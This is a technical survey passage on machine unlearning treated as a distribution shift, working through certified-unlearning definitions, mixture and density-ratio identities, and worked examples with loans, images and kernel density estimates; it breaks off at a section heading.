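# Machine unlearning as a distribution shift: estimating what the training distribution becomes when data are removed

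## Removing training data, and what is left to work with

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a machine learning model after training. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask an organisation to delete their data. Removing an example's influence from a neural network is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, over many passes through the data and spreads each example's contribution across them. Privacy is also no longer the only reason to remove data, and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) adds poisoned, copyrighted and unlawfully collected data.

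*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, used in a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. A model learns to predict age from photographs of faces, and some of the people in them later ask for their photographs to be deleted. Those photographs are the *forget set*, D_f, the part of the training set D whose influence on the model must be removed. Everyone else's photographs are the *retain set*, D_r. Running the same training procedure, A, from scratch on the retain set alone produces the *retrained model*, A(D_r).

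Researchers judge unlearning against a model retrained without the forget set, because the forget set had no influence on that model. An unlearned model may therefore keep any ability it could have learned from the remaining data. For example, a model retrained without one woman's photographs will probably still guess her age about as well as before, because it learned from thousands of other faces, and a good unlearning method should preserve that ability. Liu gives an extreme case in which the training points lie on a perfectly straight line, so removing any one of them does not change the fitted line. The unlearned model's parameters also don't have to match the retrained model's exactly. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* that two networks with very different parameters can behave almost identically, so they compare behaviour.

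### Why not simply retrain?

The obvious obstacle is the cost of training frontier models, which is growing 3.5-fold a year according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also estimated that about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing went to the final training runs of released models. No company will repeat such a run for each deletion request, but companies can collect requests and honour them together at the next scheduled retraining, as Liu suggests.

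Some training schemes reduce the computation needed for retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known, SISA, in which the developer splits the training set into separate shards, trains one model per shard and combines the models. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of full retraining when there are N shards. However, the developer has to choose this design before training and still have the shards when a deletion is needed, and the saving disappears if the forget set includes examples from every shard.

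The original training data are often unavailable. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: another organisation trained the model, the owner deleted old data to free storage, or retention and security rules forbade keeping them. Chundawat and colleagues add that a company may have only limited-time access to a commercial dataset or have to pay each time it uses one, and that public datasets can disappear.

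An organisation may have properly deleted the data it would need to honour an erasure request by retraining. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, holds that people's rights extend to a trained model as well as to the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. An earlier version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), recommended retraining as a remedy "when the controller still has the training data", so long as the burden was not disproportionate. Under the later version, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), an organisation that cannot identify the people in its training data need not keep the data just so that it can retrain on request.

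A company that builds on a model someone else trained may never have known what data went into it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the large developers, lists training data among the subjects they are least open about.

### What counts as success

Since retraining is the standard, a precise definition of unlearning has to express how close an unlearned model comes to a retrained one. Training uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples, so retraining and unlearning each produce a distribution of possible models. The definition therefore has to express how close these two distributions are.

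Basaran and colleagues use a definition that goes back to Sekhari and colleagues. An unlearning algorithm U receives the forget set, the trained model A(D) and possibly some statistics S(D) of the training data. It achieves (ε, δ)-*certified unlearning* if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(D_f, A(D), S(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(∅, A(D_r), S(D_r)) ∈ T] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words: pick any property that a model might have. The unlearned model may have that property with a probability at most e^ε times that of the retrained model, plus a small allowance δ, and the other way round. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty request. The algorithm runs on the retrained model too, with nothing to remove, so that any random noise it adds appears on both sides.

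Triantafillou and colleagues translate a slightly weaker version of the definition into a guessing game. Someone receives a single model and has to say whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Write FPR and FNR for the rates of the two possible mistakes. Then every strategy, however much computing power it uses, obeys

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ,

and again the same with FPR and FNR exchanged. At ε = δ = 0 the two rates add up to at least 1, which a coin toss achieves; this is *exact* unlearning. At ε = 0.69 (where e^ε is about 2) and δ = 0, a guesser who makes both mistakes equally often is still wrong at least a third of the time.

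Closeness alone doesn't guarantee a useful model. Radić and colleagues note that an algorithm could ignore its inputs, always draw its output from one fixed distribution, and satisfy this kind of definition perfectly while producing useless models. A separate condition on quality is therefore needed. The term "certified" also implies a proof, but many of the proofs cover only convex losses, which have a single valley, and so exclude ordinary neural networks. For most practical methods, ε and δ are not known from theory, so researchers probe the finished model.

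They usually use a *membership inference attack*, which infers from a model's behaviour, such as its confidence on an example, whether that example was in the training set. If the attack still identifies members of the forget set after unlearning, traces remain, though failure may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Three ways a distribution can shift

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a *distribution*, which describes how often every kind of example occurs. *Distribution shift* means that the distribution behind the training data differs from the one the model should now fit. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) sort these shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. To illustrate each kind, we can use a hypothetical bank that trains a model to predict default from 1,000 past loans, 600 to people in town and 400 to people in the country. Of these,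 20% of the town loans and 30% of the country loans ended in default.

Suppose the bank deletes half of the country loans, without regard to whether they were repaid. This causes *covariate shift*, in which the model's inputs occur with different frequencies, but a country borrower is exactly as likely to default as before.

If the bank instead deletes a random half of the defaulted loans, the class frequencies change, but the distribution within each class does not. Half of the defaulters lived in the country before the deletion, and half of those who remain do too. This is *label shift*, which Lemberger and Panico call prior shift.

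Or suppose a clerk had recorded 100 late payments as defaults, 60 in town and 40 in the country, and the bank deletes those records. The mix of town and country stays at 60 to 40, but the default rate in each place drops. This change in the relation between input and label is called a *concept shift*.

| Training data | Country share of loans | Default rate, town | Default rate, country | Default rate, all |
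|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 loans | 40% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Half of country loans deleted | 25% | 20% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Half of defaults deleted | 38.6% | 11.1% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| 100 misrecorded loans deleted | 40% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 15.6% |

The overall default rate falls in every case, so the bank cannot identify the shift from that rate alone. The correction still depends on which shift occurred. If a model already gave the right default probability for each place, those probabilities stay right after the covariate shift but become wrong after the other deletions.

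All of these are *structured removals*, in which the choice of records to remove depends on what they contain. In a *random removal*, such as removing 100 loans drawn by lot from the whole file, every figure in the table stays the same apart from sampling noise. There is then no shift to correct, though the model may still hold traces of those 100 loans.

### A before and an after

The distribution-shift view of unlearning treats every deletion as the bank's were treated above. The full training set is a sample from an *original distribution*, p, and the retain set is a sample from a *post-removal distribution*, p_r. The trained model fits p, and unlearning has to make it fit p_r instead. An early version of the idea appears in *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models* (Kong and Alfeld, 2022), which models the reduced training set as independent draws from a perturbed distribution.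 *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) states the idea most directly, describing unlearning as a "distribution correction task" and contrasting it with the older aim of recovering the retrained model's parameters. It also gives the forget set its own distribution, the *forget distribution* p_f, so that p is a mixture of p_r and p_f. The share of p_f in the mixture is the *forget fraction*, γ.

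This problem should be easier than ordinary distribution shift. A bank that opens in a new country has little idea how its new customers will differ from the old ones, but after a deletion the new dataset is the old one with a known part missing. Kong and Alfeld use that fact to design their estimators. Anyone who knows p, p_f and γ can work out p_r by subtraction.

The difficulty is knowing them. Kong and Alfeld compare the full training set with the reduced one, and Block and colleagues assume access to samples from both the retain set and the forget set. Without the retain set, there is no direct sample from p_r. The trained model is then the main surviving record of p, and usually a partial one. A classifier such as the bank's estimates how likely a given borrower is to default, but its outputs do not reveal how many borrowers lived in the country.

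### What the unlearner may hold

Whoever carries out the unlearning will have some combination of the following.

- The trained model. This can contain more than predictions. Many image networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network, and those layers store a running mean and variance of the training data, which *CovarNav* (2023) exploits.
- The forget set, whole or in part. A person who asks for deletion can often supply the data in question.
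- Some retained examples, perhaps a small archived subset.
- Similar data from outside, or *surrogate data*. Basaran and colleagues suggest public datasets, earlier stand-in datasets, or new photographs from the person making the request.
- Statistics saved during training, such as sums, gradients or second derivatives of the loss.

When a model is simple, saved statistics can be enough to remove data exactly. Someone who has kept only the sum and the count of 1,000 numbers can remove one of them from the average without seeing the other 999. Xue and colleagues describe a method by Cao and colleagues that extends this idea to learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. Deep networks do not reduce to a few sums, and Chundawat and colleagues observe that methods that save every training update instead need a lot of storage.

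Papers that promise unlearning "without the original data" assume access to different parts of this list. Chundawat and colleagues, who introduced the term "zero-shot machine unlearning", permit only the model's parameters and the names of the classes to be removed, with no examples. Foster, Fogarty and Schoepf (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, also use "zero-shot", but their method receives the data to be forgotten. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, also use the model and the forget set, but prefer the term "source-free", by analogy with domain adaptation. Ahmed and colleagues and Basaran and colleagues both confuse these settings when they describe the method of Chundawat and colleagues as using the forget data, which its own definition excludes.

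Other papers assume access to only part of the forget set, or to other data besides it. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, assume that the training set is inaccessible and that only a few samples of the data to be erased are available. Basaran and colleagues assume access to the model, the forget set and a surrogate dataset. These settings all lack the retain set, which is the most useful meaning of *source-free unlearning*. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions distribution shift in its title but is not source-free in this sense, since it assumes access to both the full training set and the retain set.

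The information available to an unlearner determines which requests it can serve. With only class names, it can remove a class but can't single out one person's records scattered over several classes. The available information also determines whether any method can find the correct result. Radić and colleagues show this with a small example in the "forget-only" setting, where the unlearner has the model and the forget set but no retained data, training logs, checkpoints, gradients or extra statistics. A learner looks at points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one as its threshold. One dataset has positive points at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 9, so both produce the threshold 3. If the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearner has the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so no algorithm can be right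 in both. The missing information has to come from a model that stored more than its task required, from something saved during training, or from an assumption about what the unavailable data looked like.

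## The post-removal distribution as a correction to the original one

Suppose a company has trained an image generator on 1,000 pictures: 500 landscapes, 300 animals and 200 portraits. It then receives requests to delete 200 of them: 20 landscapes, 40 animals and 140 portraits. The company can subtract the deleted pictures from the old totals to find that 480 landscapes, 260 animals and 60 portraits remain, without looking at any of the remaining pictures. The distribution-shift view of unlearning applies the same arithmetic to probabilities.

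### Subtracting the forget distribution

Block and colleagues attach a label S to every example z, equal to 1 if the example stays in the training set and 0 if it goes. Then p_r is the distribution of examples with S = 1, p_f is that of examples with S = 0, and γ is the probability that S = 0. Every example has one label or the other, so

p(z) = (1 − γ) · p_r(z) + γ · p_f(z),

and solving for p_r gives

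p_r(z) = (p(z) − γ · p_f(z)) / (1 − γ).

For the pictures, γ = 0.2, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p_f = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The formula gives p_r = (0.6, 0.325, 0.075), which matches 480, 260 and 60 pictures out of 800.

The same relation also has a form that multiplies instead of subtracting. By Bayes' rule, P(S = 1 | z) = (1 − γ) · p_r(z) / p(z), and therefore

p_r(z) / p(z) = P(retained | z) / (1 − γ).

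An example's density ratio is its retention probability divided by the fraction of all the data that remains. Of the 200 portraits, 60 remain, so a portrait has a retention probability of 0.3 and a density ratio of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

| | p | p_f | p_r | Retention probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Animals | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.867 | 1.083 |
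| Portraits | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.375 |

Because no retention probability exceeds 1, no density ratio can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 1.25 here. A removal can eliminate one kind of example, but it can raise the share of the others by at most this factor. Kong and Alfeld assume a bound of this kind, although in the mixture it follows from the limit on retention probabilities.

Statisticians already knew this relation from the study of sample selection bias, where some members of a population are less likely than others to end up in a dataset. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) treats the biased data as draws from the true distribution, conditional on selection, and recovers the true distribution by weighting each selected example by P(selected)/P(selected | z). This fails if some kind of example has no chance of selection. Unlearning goes from the full distribution to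 the selected part, so it multiplies by the retention probability instead of dividing by it. A retention probability of zero is then not a problem, because it just makes p_r(z) zero.

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes selection as a shift from a source distribution (the population) to a target distribution (the selected sample). In that setting, anything impossible under the source is also impossible under the target. For unlearning, this means the post-removal distribution contains no new kinds of example.

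### How errors grow

In practice the company knows p only through its trained model, which will be somewhat wrong. Suppose the generator produces portraits 13% of the time instead of 20%, and makes up the difference with landscapes. The subtraction then gives portraits a probability of (0.13 − 0.14)/0.8 = −0.0125, which is impossible.

Subtraction divides every error in p by 1 − γ, so the error of 0.07 becomes 0.0875. This has little effect for landscapes, where a 14% overestimate of p becomes a 15% overestimate of p_r. For portraits, an error of 35% becomes one of 117%. In general, the relative error in p_r is the relative error in p divided by the retention probability. The method is therefore least reliable for the kinds of example that had the largest share removed, which is where unlearning most needs accurate estimates.

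Multiplying by the correct density ratio avoids negative probabilities. The faulty generator's 13% is multiplied by 0.375, which gives about 0.046 after the three shares are rescaled to sum to one. This estimate is too low but usable. However, the retention probability must then come from a source other than the faulty p. The usual source is a classifier trained to tell retained examples from removed ones, which requires some retained examples.

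*Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (2024) approximates the distribution of the retained data with a model fitted to the internal representations of the full training set, on the grounds that the forget set is always far smaller. It also fits a separate model to the forget data. The mixture identity can be rearranged as p − p_r = γ(p_f − p_r), so the total variation distance between p and p_r is at most γ. The approximation is therefore reasonable overall when the removal is small, but the change is concentrated where the forget data are. If the 140 deleted portraits came from a collection of 100,000 pictures with only 200 portraits in it, γ would be 0.0014, yet the share of portraits should fall to about 30% of what it was.

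### The same subtraction for the loss

Training looks for parameters w that make the average loss small. Write R(w), R_r(w) and R_f(w) for the expected loss under p, p_r and p_f. The average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

R_r(w) = (R(w) − γ · R_f(w)) / (1 − γ).

When k of n training examples are removed, the average loss on the remaining examples equals n/(n − k) times the average loss on the full set, minus k/(n − k) times the average loss on the removed examples. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev et al., 2025) derives this formula for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise.

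The retrained model minimises R_r, and the right side of the identity involves only the full data and the forget data. If the trained model can replace the full data, unlearning does not require access to the retain set.

A trained model is a poor substitute for R, though, because its parameters show only where R was lowest. There the gradient of R is about zero, so the gradient of R_r is −γ/(1 − γ) times the gradient of R_f. The correct first step is therefore gradient ascent on the forget set, a small parameter change that raises the loss on the removed examples. But once the parameters move, the gradient of R is no longer zero and should begin to pull them back. Without that pull, continued ascent ruins the model. When Alberti and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent for 60 steps to remove one celebrity's face from a generator, the similarity between the original photograph and the model's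 reconstruction of it fell from 0.87 to 0.02. But the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 30.3 to 334.3.

*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) saves the missing pull in advance. The paper explicitly describes unlearning as a distribution shift problem and considers deletion requests that arrive one after another. Before the first request, the method computes the gradient of R at the original parameters and stores it. At each request, it subtracts the gradients of the newly removed examples and takes one step from the original parameters. The method never returns to the training data, but the operator must compute the stored gradient while the data still exist. Another part of the objective sums over all earlier deletions, so the operator also has to keep the deleted records.

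Alberti and colleagues had the full data, so their experiments show how the exact identity works without that obstacle. Their dataset had 30,000 faces, so removing one gives the forget term a weight of 1/29,999. After 60 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the other faces, which minimises exactly R_r, the similarity was still 0.87. They then kept the subtracted form but raised the weight of the forget term until its gradient was about a tenth the size of the other term's. Two variants reduced the similarity to 0.36 and 0.32 without harming image quality. This worked in practice, but the reweighted objective is no longer the loss on the retained data, so the identity does not guarantee what minimising it will produce.

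*ReTrack* (2025) draws noisy images from around the removed pictures and reweights them so that the expected loss stays the same. This speeds up unlearning, but computing the weights requires the retained pictures.

In the loss identity, subtracting the removed examples' loss accounts for the whole distribution shift, because R_r is the expected loss under the shifted distribution. *Towards Independence Criterion in Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2024) adds a separate term for the shift, arguing that influence functions, which estimate how the fitted parameters would move if one example's weight changed, do not adequately reflect it. If an influence-function update falls short, the more likely cause is its approximation of how far the minimum moves.

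For a Bayesian model, which keeps a whole distribution over possible parameters θ, the subtraction becomes a division. The probability of θ given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of every training example, so removing examples means dividing their likelihood back out:

P(θ | D_r) ∝ P(θ | D) / P(D_f | θ).

Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, apply this relation to parameter samples drawn before the deletion. They reweight the samples to represent the distribution of parameters given only the retained data, without needing access to those data. This works only if the old samples include parameters that would be likely after retraining. They therefore assume a small forget set and draw candidates from a flattened distribution, which covers a wider range of parameters. This kind of sampling works poorly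 for models with many parameters, so they tested the method on problems of moderate size, such as predicting diabetes and detecting phishing pages.

### Which predictions change

A classifier predicts a label y from features x, so the useful quantity is p_r(y | x). Applying the ratio identity to the pair (x, y), and then to x alone, gives

p_r(x, y) = p(x, y) · P(retained | x, y) / (1 − γ),

p_r(x) = p(x) · P(retained | x) / (1 − γ).

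Dividing one by the other cancels 1 − γ:

p_r(y | x) = p(y | x) · P(retained | x, y) / P(retained | x).

If the removal depends only on x, the two retention probabilities are equal and p_r(y | x) = p(y | x). *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) defines covariate shift by this condition, and the bank's deletion of half its country loans met it. The Bayes-optimal prediction, the best guess given the true distribution, stays the same for every borrower.

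This holds only where data remain. If the bank deleted all its country loans, the formula for a country borrower would be zero divided by zero, and a retrained model would have to extrapolate from the town loans. A simple model can also change where data remain. A straight line fitted to curved data follows the curve best where examples are dense, so thinning out one region tilts the line even though the curve has not changed.

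If the removal depends on the label, the optimal prediction changes. *How to be fair?* (2024) studies datasets in which the chance of inclusion depends on a person's label and group. It proves that, within a group, such selection multiplies the odds of one label against the other by the ratio of their retention probabilities. When the bank deletes a random half of its defaulted loans, it keeps each default with probability 0.5 and every repaid loan, so the odds of default halve for every borrower. A borrower with a 60% chance of default before the deletion has a 43% chance after it, and the best guess changes from default to repayment.

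Removal can also depend on both the features and the label. When the bank deleted the 100 loans that its clerk had misrecorded, it removed 60 of the 120 recorded defaults in town but only 40 of the 120 in the countryside. The odds of default fall by half in town and by a third in the countryside, so one correction for all borrowers would be wrong.

### Why a classifier is not enough

Correcting the classifier requires P(retained | x, y). From the mixture identity, this equals

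1 − γ · p_f(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y | x)).

The forget set gives p_f and the classifier gives p(y | x), but neither gives p(x), the frequency of each kind of input. Lemberger and Panico point out that one can derive a predictor from the full distribution but can't recover the full distribution from a predictor.

Suppose the bank has lost its files but still has its classifier, which estimates a 20% default rate in town, and a list of 60 defaulted town loans to delete. If it held 600 town loans, 120 of them had defaulted, and deletion leaves 60 defaults among 540 loans, a rate of 11.1%. If it held 1,200, the new rate is 15.8%. If it held 300, the 60 loans were all the town defaults, and the new rate is zero. The classifier and the forget set are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to determine the new rate.

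A generative model can supply the missing frequencies, since it represents the distribution of the examples themselves. Anyone with only a classifier needs saved statistics. Shen and colleagues rewrite the correction as

p_r(y | x) ∝ [p_r(y) / p(y)] · [p_r(x | y) / p(x | y)] · p(y | x).

The factor p(x)/p_r(x) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The ratio of label frequencies comes from counting each class before and after the deletion. To estimate the ratio of feature distributions within a class, the method projects the data onto a few random directions, fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) to each class, and updates its mean and covariance as records are deleted. These estimates require the class counts, means and covariances saved from the original data.

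### What the correction assumes

Four assumptions stand behind the identities when someone uses them with a trained model in place of the data.

The most demanding assumption is that the model has learned p. Block and colleagues assume this directly. Kong and Alfeld assume that the learning algorithm gets closer to the true distribution as the training set grows. They show that if a model trained on N examples is within ε_N of the true distribution, and the density ratio is at most B, then for some estimate of the ratio the corrected model is within 2(ε_{N−N′} + B · ε_N) of the model retrained without the N′ removed examples. Their measure of distance gives most weight to examples that the original model generates often, so the bound is weakest for rare examples, including those that a person might most want deleted.

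The correction also requires the forget fraction, γ. A company that has a complete list of deletions and knows the size of its training set can calculate it as k/n, but someone working with another organisation's model may not know n. An error in γ matters as much as an error in p. If the picture company took γ to be 0.25 instead of 0.2, it would estimate the share of portraits at 0.033, less than half of the correct 0.075. Any value above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, makes the estimated share negative, which at least shows that something is wrong.

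The forget set has to represent p_f. If the request is to delete particular records, those records are the forget set and there is nothing to estimate, but for a topic or behaviour, the forget set is usually only a sample of the relevant data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a partial set does not determine what the behaviour is. A hundred violent passages from one series of novels could represent violence, the series or its author, and each reading gives a different p_f.

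The support of the original distribution, meaning the set of examples to which it gives some probability, must contain the support of the forget distribution. This is automatic when the forget set came from the training data, but a trained model may still give almost no probability to an unusual training example, and the subtraction then gives a negative result. A corrected classifier also needs retained data near every input on which people will use it. The retained and forgotten data need not overlap. If they don't, every retention probability is 0 or 1, and the correction filters out some examples and rescales the rest.

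Without the forget set and γ, the problem becomes an older one in robust statistics. Block and colleagues compare their mixture to Huber's contamination model, in which some of the data come from an unwanted distribution. *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (2020) works with such a mixture, μ = (1 − λ)μ* + λν, where μ* is the clean distribution and ν the contamination. The examples from ν are unmarked, so ν cannot be subtracted. The method instead assumes that the clean data cluster tightly around a good model and that the contamination does not cluster around any model.

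An unlearner has the advantage of knowing which examples to remove. A robust statistician doesn't know which examples are corrupted, and relies on the assumption that the good data are more tightly clustered than the corrupted data. The corresponding assumption can fail badly in unlearning, because the forget set may be more tightly clustered than the retain set, for example when it contains many near-identical copies of one document. The forget set may also look exactly like the retain set.

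### Removals that shift nothing

If the removed records are a uniform random sample of the training data, then p_f = p, and the mixture identity gives p_r = p. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so a model that had learned p exactly would need no change.

Real models do need to change, because they learn partly from the particular sample they saw. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues removed 400 randomly chosen images in each of 20 rounds and retrained a model for comparison. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the retrained model correctly classified 97.6% of the retained images, 91.8% of the removed ones and 91.2% of test images. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 75.6%, 42.7% and 42.5%. Because the removed images were chosen at random, the accuracy gap between retained and removed images comes from training on one group and not the other.

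When data are removed at random, the ratios that Shen and colleagues estimate should equal 1 apart from sampling noise, so there is almost nothing to correct. This may be why they had to multiply the correction term by 100,000 or more on CIFAR-10. The term lowered accuracy on the removed images from 94.1% to 92.5%, closer to the retrained model's 91.8%. However, a membership inference attack still succeeded on 72.6% of those images, compared with 64.4% for the retrained model.

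Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition by Feldman that measures this effect for a single record. The *memorization score* of a training example (x, y) is the probability that a model trained on the full dataset predicts y for x, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. They illustrate it with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can reproduce the label, while a model trained without it is very unlikely to, so the score is close to 1. Removing one mislabelled photograph from a million barely changes the distribution of photographs, but the retrained model still gives a different answer for that photograph.

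The identities have an exact version for this case if p is the distribution of the training sample itself, which gives each of the n records probability 1/n. Removing k records sets their probabilities to zero and raises each of the others to 1/(n − k). But using this version without the data would require a model that had stored every record, and the accuracy figures above show that models store the records only in part.

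A change in the sample is easily mistaken for a shift in the population. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* gives a formal condition under which a deletion causes a shift, which is that it removes more or less than its overall share of records from some region of the data. The condition is meant for biased requests, such as a wave of them from one country or about one sensitive topic, and it identifies these well when the regions are large. But even a random deletion satisfies it, because a small enough region around any deleted record loses all its records. The condition therefore shows that the sample has changed, which is true of every deletion, but not whether the underlying distribution has.

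Whether the sample or the population matters depends on the purpose of the removal request. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the name "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples, and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole subdistribution they come from. They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises those circles because many other circles remain, but it may fail on the star because few other stars remain. Unlearning would make it fail on all circles and stars. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour to be removed. A privacy request normally calls for untraining, and removing a dangerous capability calls for unlearning.

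When the goal is to remove a whole domain, such as toxic language, the model retrained without a given list of examples is no longer the obvious standard. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) replaces it with two conditions on the KL divergence to the edited data distribution p. Given a distribution p₁ to forget and a distribution p₂ to preserve, it requires KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε, so that p is far from p₁ and close to p₂. In the picture collection, the deletion raises KL(p₁ ‖ p) from 0.63 to 1.29, which would satisfy the first condition for α = 1.

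The standard matters because a domain may be too large to delete in full. Pandey (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, warns that deleting a random part of it may give no guarantee about the distribution. If toxic text makes up 20% of a training set and the developer deletes a random half of it, toxic text still makes up 11% of what is left and is just as varied as before. Both works therefore treat choosing which examples to delete as part of the problem.

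## Estimating the density ratio from samples

The picture company could find its density ratios by counting because it had only three kinds of picture. Counting does not work on real data such as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, because each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions and almost no two images share a point. Another approach is to fit one density to the full training set and another to the retain set, then divide the second by the first. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, warn that this works badly without a good parametric model, because estimating even one density is hard. Fitting the second density also means training a new model on the retain set, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

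Statisticians therefore estimate the ratio directly. In 2022 Kong and Alfeld gave the first full account of how to use direct estimation to delete data from generative models. Their largest experiments used small images of handwritten digits and clothing, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but newer methods follow much the same plan. The old model stays unchanged, and a second model, which takes less compute to train, learns the density ratio from the full training set and the retain set. The old model then generates candidate samples, and a filter based on the ratio keeps only some of them.

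### Learning the ratio with a classifier

Because the density ratio is a rescaled retention probability, an ordinary classifier can learn it. Label every training example "removed" or "retained", and train the classifier to output f(x), the probability that an example like x belongs to the forget set. With N training examples and N′ removals, the density ratio is

ρ(x) = N/(N − N′) · (1 − f(x)).

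For the company's portraits, f = 0.7 and the ratio is 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375, as before.

Kong and Alfeld give a formula that looks different:

ρ(x) = N/(N − N′) · (1 − f(x))/(1 + f(x)).

The formula is correct, but with f = 0.7 it gives 0.22, which is wrong because the classifier was trained on the wrong data. The formula comes from the standard way of comparing two datasets, which is to pool them and train a classifier to guess which dataset each example came from. Here the two datasets are the full training set and the retain set, so each retained example enters the pool twice and each removed example enters once.

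Suppose the neighbourhood of x contains a removed examples and b retained ones. The pool counts each retained example twice, so it holds a + 2b examples there, and f = a/(a + 2b). Then 1 − f = 2b/(a + 2b) and 1 + f = (2a + 2b)/(a + 2b), and dividing the first by the second gives b/(a + b). This is the retained share of the neighbourhood, which is also what 1 − f equals when the classifier sees every example once. For the portraits, the pool holds 140 removed pictures and 120 copies of retained ones, so f = 0.538 and the formula gives 0.375 again. Counting each example once is simpler. Using a classifier from one version with the formula from the other is an error.

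### The kernel density case

Kernel density estimation is a simple generative model for which the right answer is known exactly. It places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every training example and averages the bumps. Write K(x − x_i) for the height at x of the bump on example x_i. Retraining just means leaving out the bumps of the removed examples, so the ratio of the retrained density to the original one is

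ρ(x) = N/(N − N′) · [sum of K(x − x_i) over retained examples] / [sum of K(x − x_i) over all examples].

Suppose four training points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a bump of width 1, and the point at 0 is deleted. At x = 0, the four bumps have relative heights of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The retained bumps make up 0.753 of the total of 1.753, or 43%, and multiplying by 4/3 gives a density ratio of 0.57. More than half of the density at the deleted point remains because the neighbours' bumps overlap it. If the bumps had a width of 0.1, almost none would remain. At x = 3, the retained bumps make up 99.4% of the total, and the ratio is 1.32, just under its maximum of 4/3.

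A classifier that weights nearby examples by the same bumps, and counts retained examples twice, reproduces this ratio exactly if its bumps are as wide as the model's. If the model used a width of 0.1 and the classifier a width of 1, the estimated ratio at the deleted point would be 0.57, when the correct value is practically zero. The correction has to match the difference between two trained models, so an estimator that smooths the data more than the model did will remove too little of a deleted example.

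### Learning the ratio with a neural network

For images, Kong and Alfeld use a variational estimator, which finds the ratio by solving an optimisation problem. A neural network T assigns a number to every image, and training maximises

[average of T(x) over the retain set] − [average of exp(T(x) − 1) over the full training set].

To see why this yields the ratio, look at a single x. It contributes p_r(x) · T(x) − p(x) · exp(T(x) − 1), and this is largest where its derivative with respect to T(x) is zero, which means p_r(x) = p(x) · exp(T(x) − 1). The best network therefore satisfies

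exp(T(x) − 1) = p_r(x)/p(x).

At that point the objective equals the KL divergence from p_r to p. Other divergences give other objectives, and one of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, leads back to the pooled classifier. (The paper prints the second term as exp(T(x)) − 1, apparently a misprint, which would make every ratio too small by a factor of e. A constant factor does not change which samples the filter favours.)

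With enough data, the network approaches the ratio of the true distributions. Kong and Alfeld acknowledge that this is not quite the ratio needed for deletion, which is the one between the retrained model and the original. The two ratios agree only if both models have learned their distributions well, and they have not done so for memorised records.

A classifier that is too flexible can overfit. A network that fitted both datasets perfectly would assign a ratio of 0 to every removed example and N/(N − N′) to every retained one, but its ratios for newly generated images, the ones that matter, could be almost anything. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) guards against overfitting with a standard method called cross-fitting. It splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. On a dataset of online comments, represented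 by vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B, a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one 97% of the time. The paper uses the scores to choose which examples to delete, not to correct a model's output.

### Why this ratio is easier than most

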